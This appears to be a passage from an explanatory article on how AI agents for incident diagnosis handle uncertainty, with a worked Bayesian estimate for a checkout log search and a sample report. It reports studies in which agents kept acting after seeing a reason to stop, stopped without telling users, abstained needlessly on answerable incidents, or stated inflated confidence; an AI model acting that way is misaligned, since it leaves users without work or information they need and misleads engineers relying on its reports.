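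Those models are now old, and giving a single answer to a question is simpler than investigating with tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which means the agent should complete one but decline the other or ask for clarification. A model scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

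The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at declining them. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. The leading models have since changed, so the exact scores are out of date.

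Agents did worst when the evidence conflicted, getting an average of 28% of pairs right. In one task, a file's own data gave its version as 2024, but an official register gave 2025. An agent faces a similar conflict when checkout's log is clean but the gateway reports failures. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after agents had seen it in a tool's output and continued anyway. In 17.8% of the tasks they should have declined, agents took no harmful action but never told the user that they had stopped or why, which leaves an engineer with nothing to act on.

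### Confidence in incident diagnosis

A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for a hedge. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) examines a system that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic. The model stated a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of the diagnoses, however difficult the case. Its confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the diagnoses that needed review, scoring 0.57 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

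The system's designers hoped to do better with a score based on the validity of the cited evidence, agreement between repeated runs and agreement between models. This score varied much more from case to case, but it didn't predict correctness either. Agreement may be weak evidence because models that read the same incomplete log can make the same mistake.

*ARGUS* also has a program assign the confidence label, based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources consulted. This prevents the model from inflating the label to make its answer seem more certain. But a misspelled query that returns an empty list without an error would probably count as a successful call, so the label could be high even when the agent searched in the wrong place.

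Past results can correct a model's confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. Their confidence was still useful for ranking cases, but it needed recalibration before it could be used as a probability. *PACE-LM* (2023), an early attempt in cloud operations, showed GPT-4 similar past incidents before asking it to judge a proposed root cause, then converted its judgement into a well-calibrated score. However, records of past incidents leave out failures that nobody noticed.

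Training can reduce overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a small model initially gave more than 50% confidence to 92.2% of its wrong answers on one set of questions. After training, that share fell to 4.0% while accuracy stayed at about 36%, so the model had become better at identifying its weak answers without learning more facts. Nobody has shown the same for conclusions drawn from missing log entries, so for now an agent should calculate the chance of a fault from measured detection rates where it can.

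### A report on the checkout search

Suppose an agent has searched the shop's records for a checkout failure between 10:00 and 10:10. It found no errors, but the drop counter and the line counts show that no log lines from checkout reached the log store between 10:04 and 10:06. The prior probability of a fault is 20%, and checkout logged an error in 90% of past failures discovered through customer complaints.

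If a brief fault was equally likely at any moment in the ten minutes, it had an 80% chance of falling outside the gap. The detection probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of a fault after the search is

```
0.2 × 0.28 / (0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8)  ≈  6.5%
```

The store also holds traces for a random 1% of requests, with no failures among them. If a fault affected 20 requests, the sample would miss it 82% of the time. Including this would lower the estimate to 5.4%, but only if the log and the traces miss faults independently. A freeze can keep a failure out of both, so the agent uses the higher figure. Its report could look like this:

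| | |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Checkout probably did not fail between 10:00 and 10:10. |
| Remaining probability | About 6.5%, down from 20% before the search. If checkout logs between 80% and 95% of its failures, the range is 5.7% to 8.3%. |
| Searched | Error lines from `checkout-svc`, all twelve copies: none. The same search without the error filter returned 16,900 lines, so the name and access were correct. |
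| Sampling rate | Logs: every line. Traces: 1% of requests, or 21 of about 2,120. None failed, but this sample is too small to rule out a fault. |
| Known gap | No log lines from checkout reached the store from 10:04 to 10:06. |
| Not covered | Faults that raise no error, such as a wrong price. |
| Next check | Count failed responses from checkout in the gateway's log, 10:04 to 10:06. If there are none, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.4%. |

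The last figure assumes that the gateway's log catches 90% of faults in the gap. An engineer who disagrees with the prior can use a different one, because the search result is about 3.6 times as likely if checkout is healthy as if it has failed. If the prior chance of a fault is 50%, the chance after the search is 22%, which is too high for an all-clear.

A program can fill in much of this table. The harness or the store records the queries, row counts, sampling rates and gaps, and a model that writes them from memory may get them wrong. Zhao and colleagues propose that agents keep an observation ledger for this purpose. For each request, the ledger records the hypothesis under test, the time range, the source version, the cost, and whether the returned evidence was complete. A later reader can then distinguish a justified finding of absence from missing telemetry.

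### Does hedging only pass the problem on?

A critic could object that a hedge returns the problem to an engineer who knows less about it, having read none of the thousands of lines that the agent has read. Zhao and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn that a system can appear more accurate by transferring unresolved work to operators, and they want evaluators to report how often it abstains and how often people have to step in. On Zhu and Pu's rich traces, GPT-5.6 Sol needlessly abstained in 34% of answerable incidents under the elimination prompt. At that rate, a team with 50 answerable incidents a week would get 17 of them back.

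The objection holds for a bare "unknown" and for an agent that recommends a check it could have run itself. If the agent in the checkout example has access to the gateway's log, it should run that query before it reports anything. A hedge is justified only for the doubt that remains after the agent has run every worthwhile check available to it.

A confident answer doesn't remove doubt that the records leave open. If a freeze and a link fault leave the same records and are equally common, an agent that always names one will be wrong half the time, and the engineer can't tell when. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industry, notes that confident wrong advice can encourage people to trust automation too much. It adds that people may ignore correct advice if it sounds too unsure, so an agent shouldn't hedge a well-supported conclusion just to avoid being wrong.

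The agent may know the logs better than the engineer does, but the engineer may know that someone changed checkout at 09:55, or may have permission to run a test payment. In 20 of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the software could advise or investigate but not change the running service, so a person still had to decide what to do. The checkout report gives that person a likely answer, identifies a two-minute gap and suggests a specific query to run.

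A shop assistant answering a customer's complaint can't act on a 6.5% chance of a fault or search the gateway's log. The agent should give the assistant a recommended action, such as asking the customer to check for a charge before paying again, and send the full report to an engineer.
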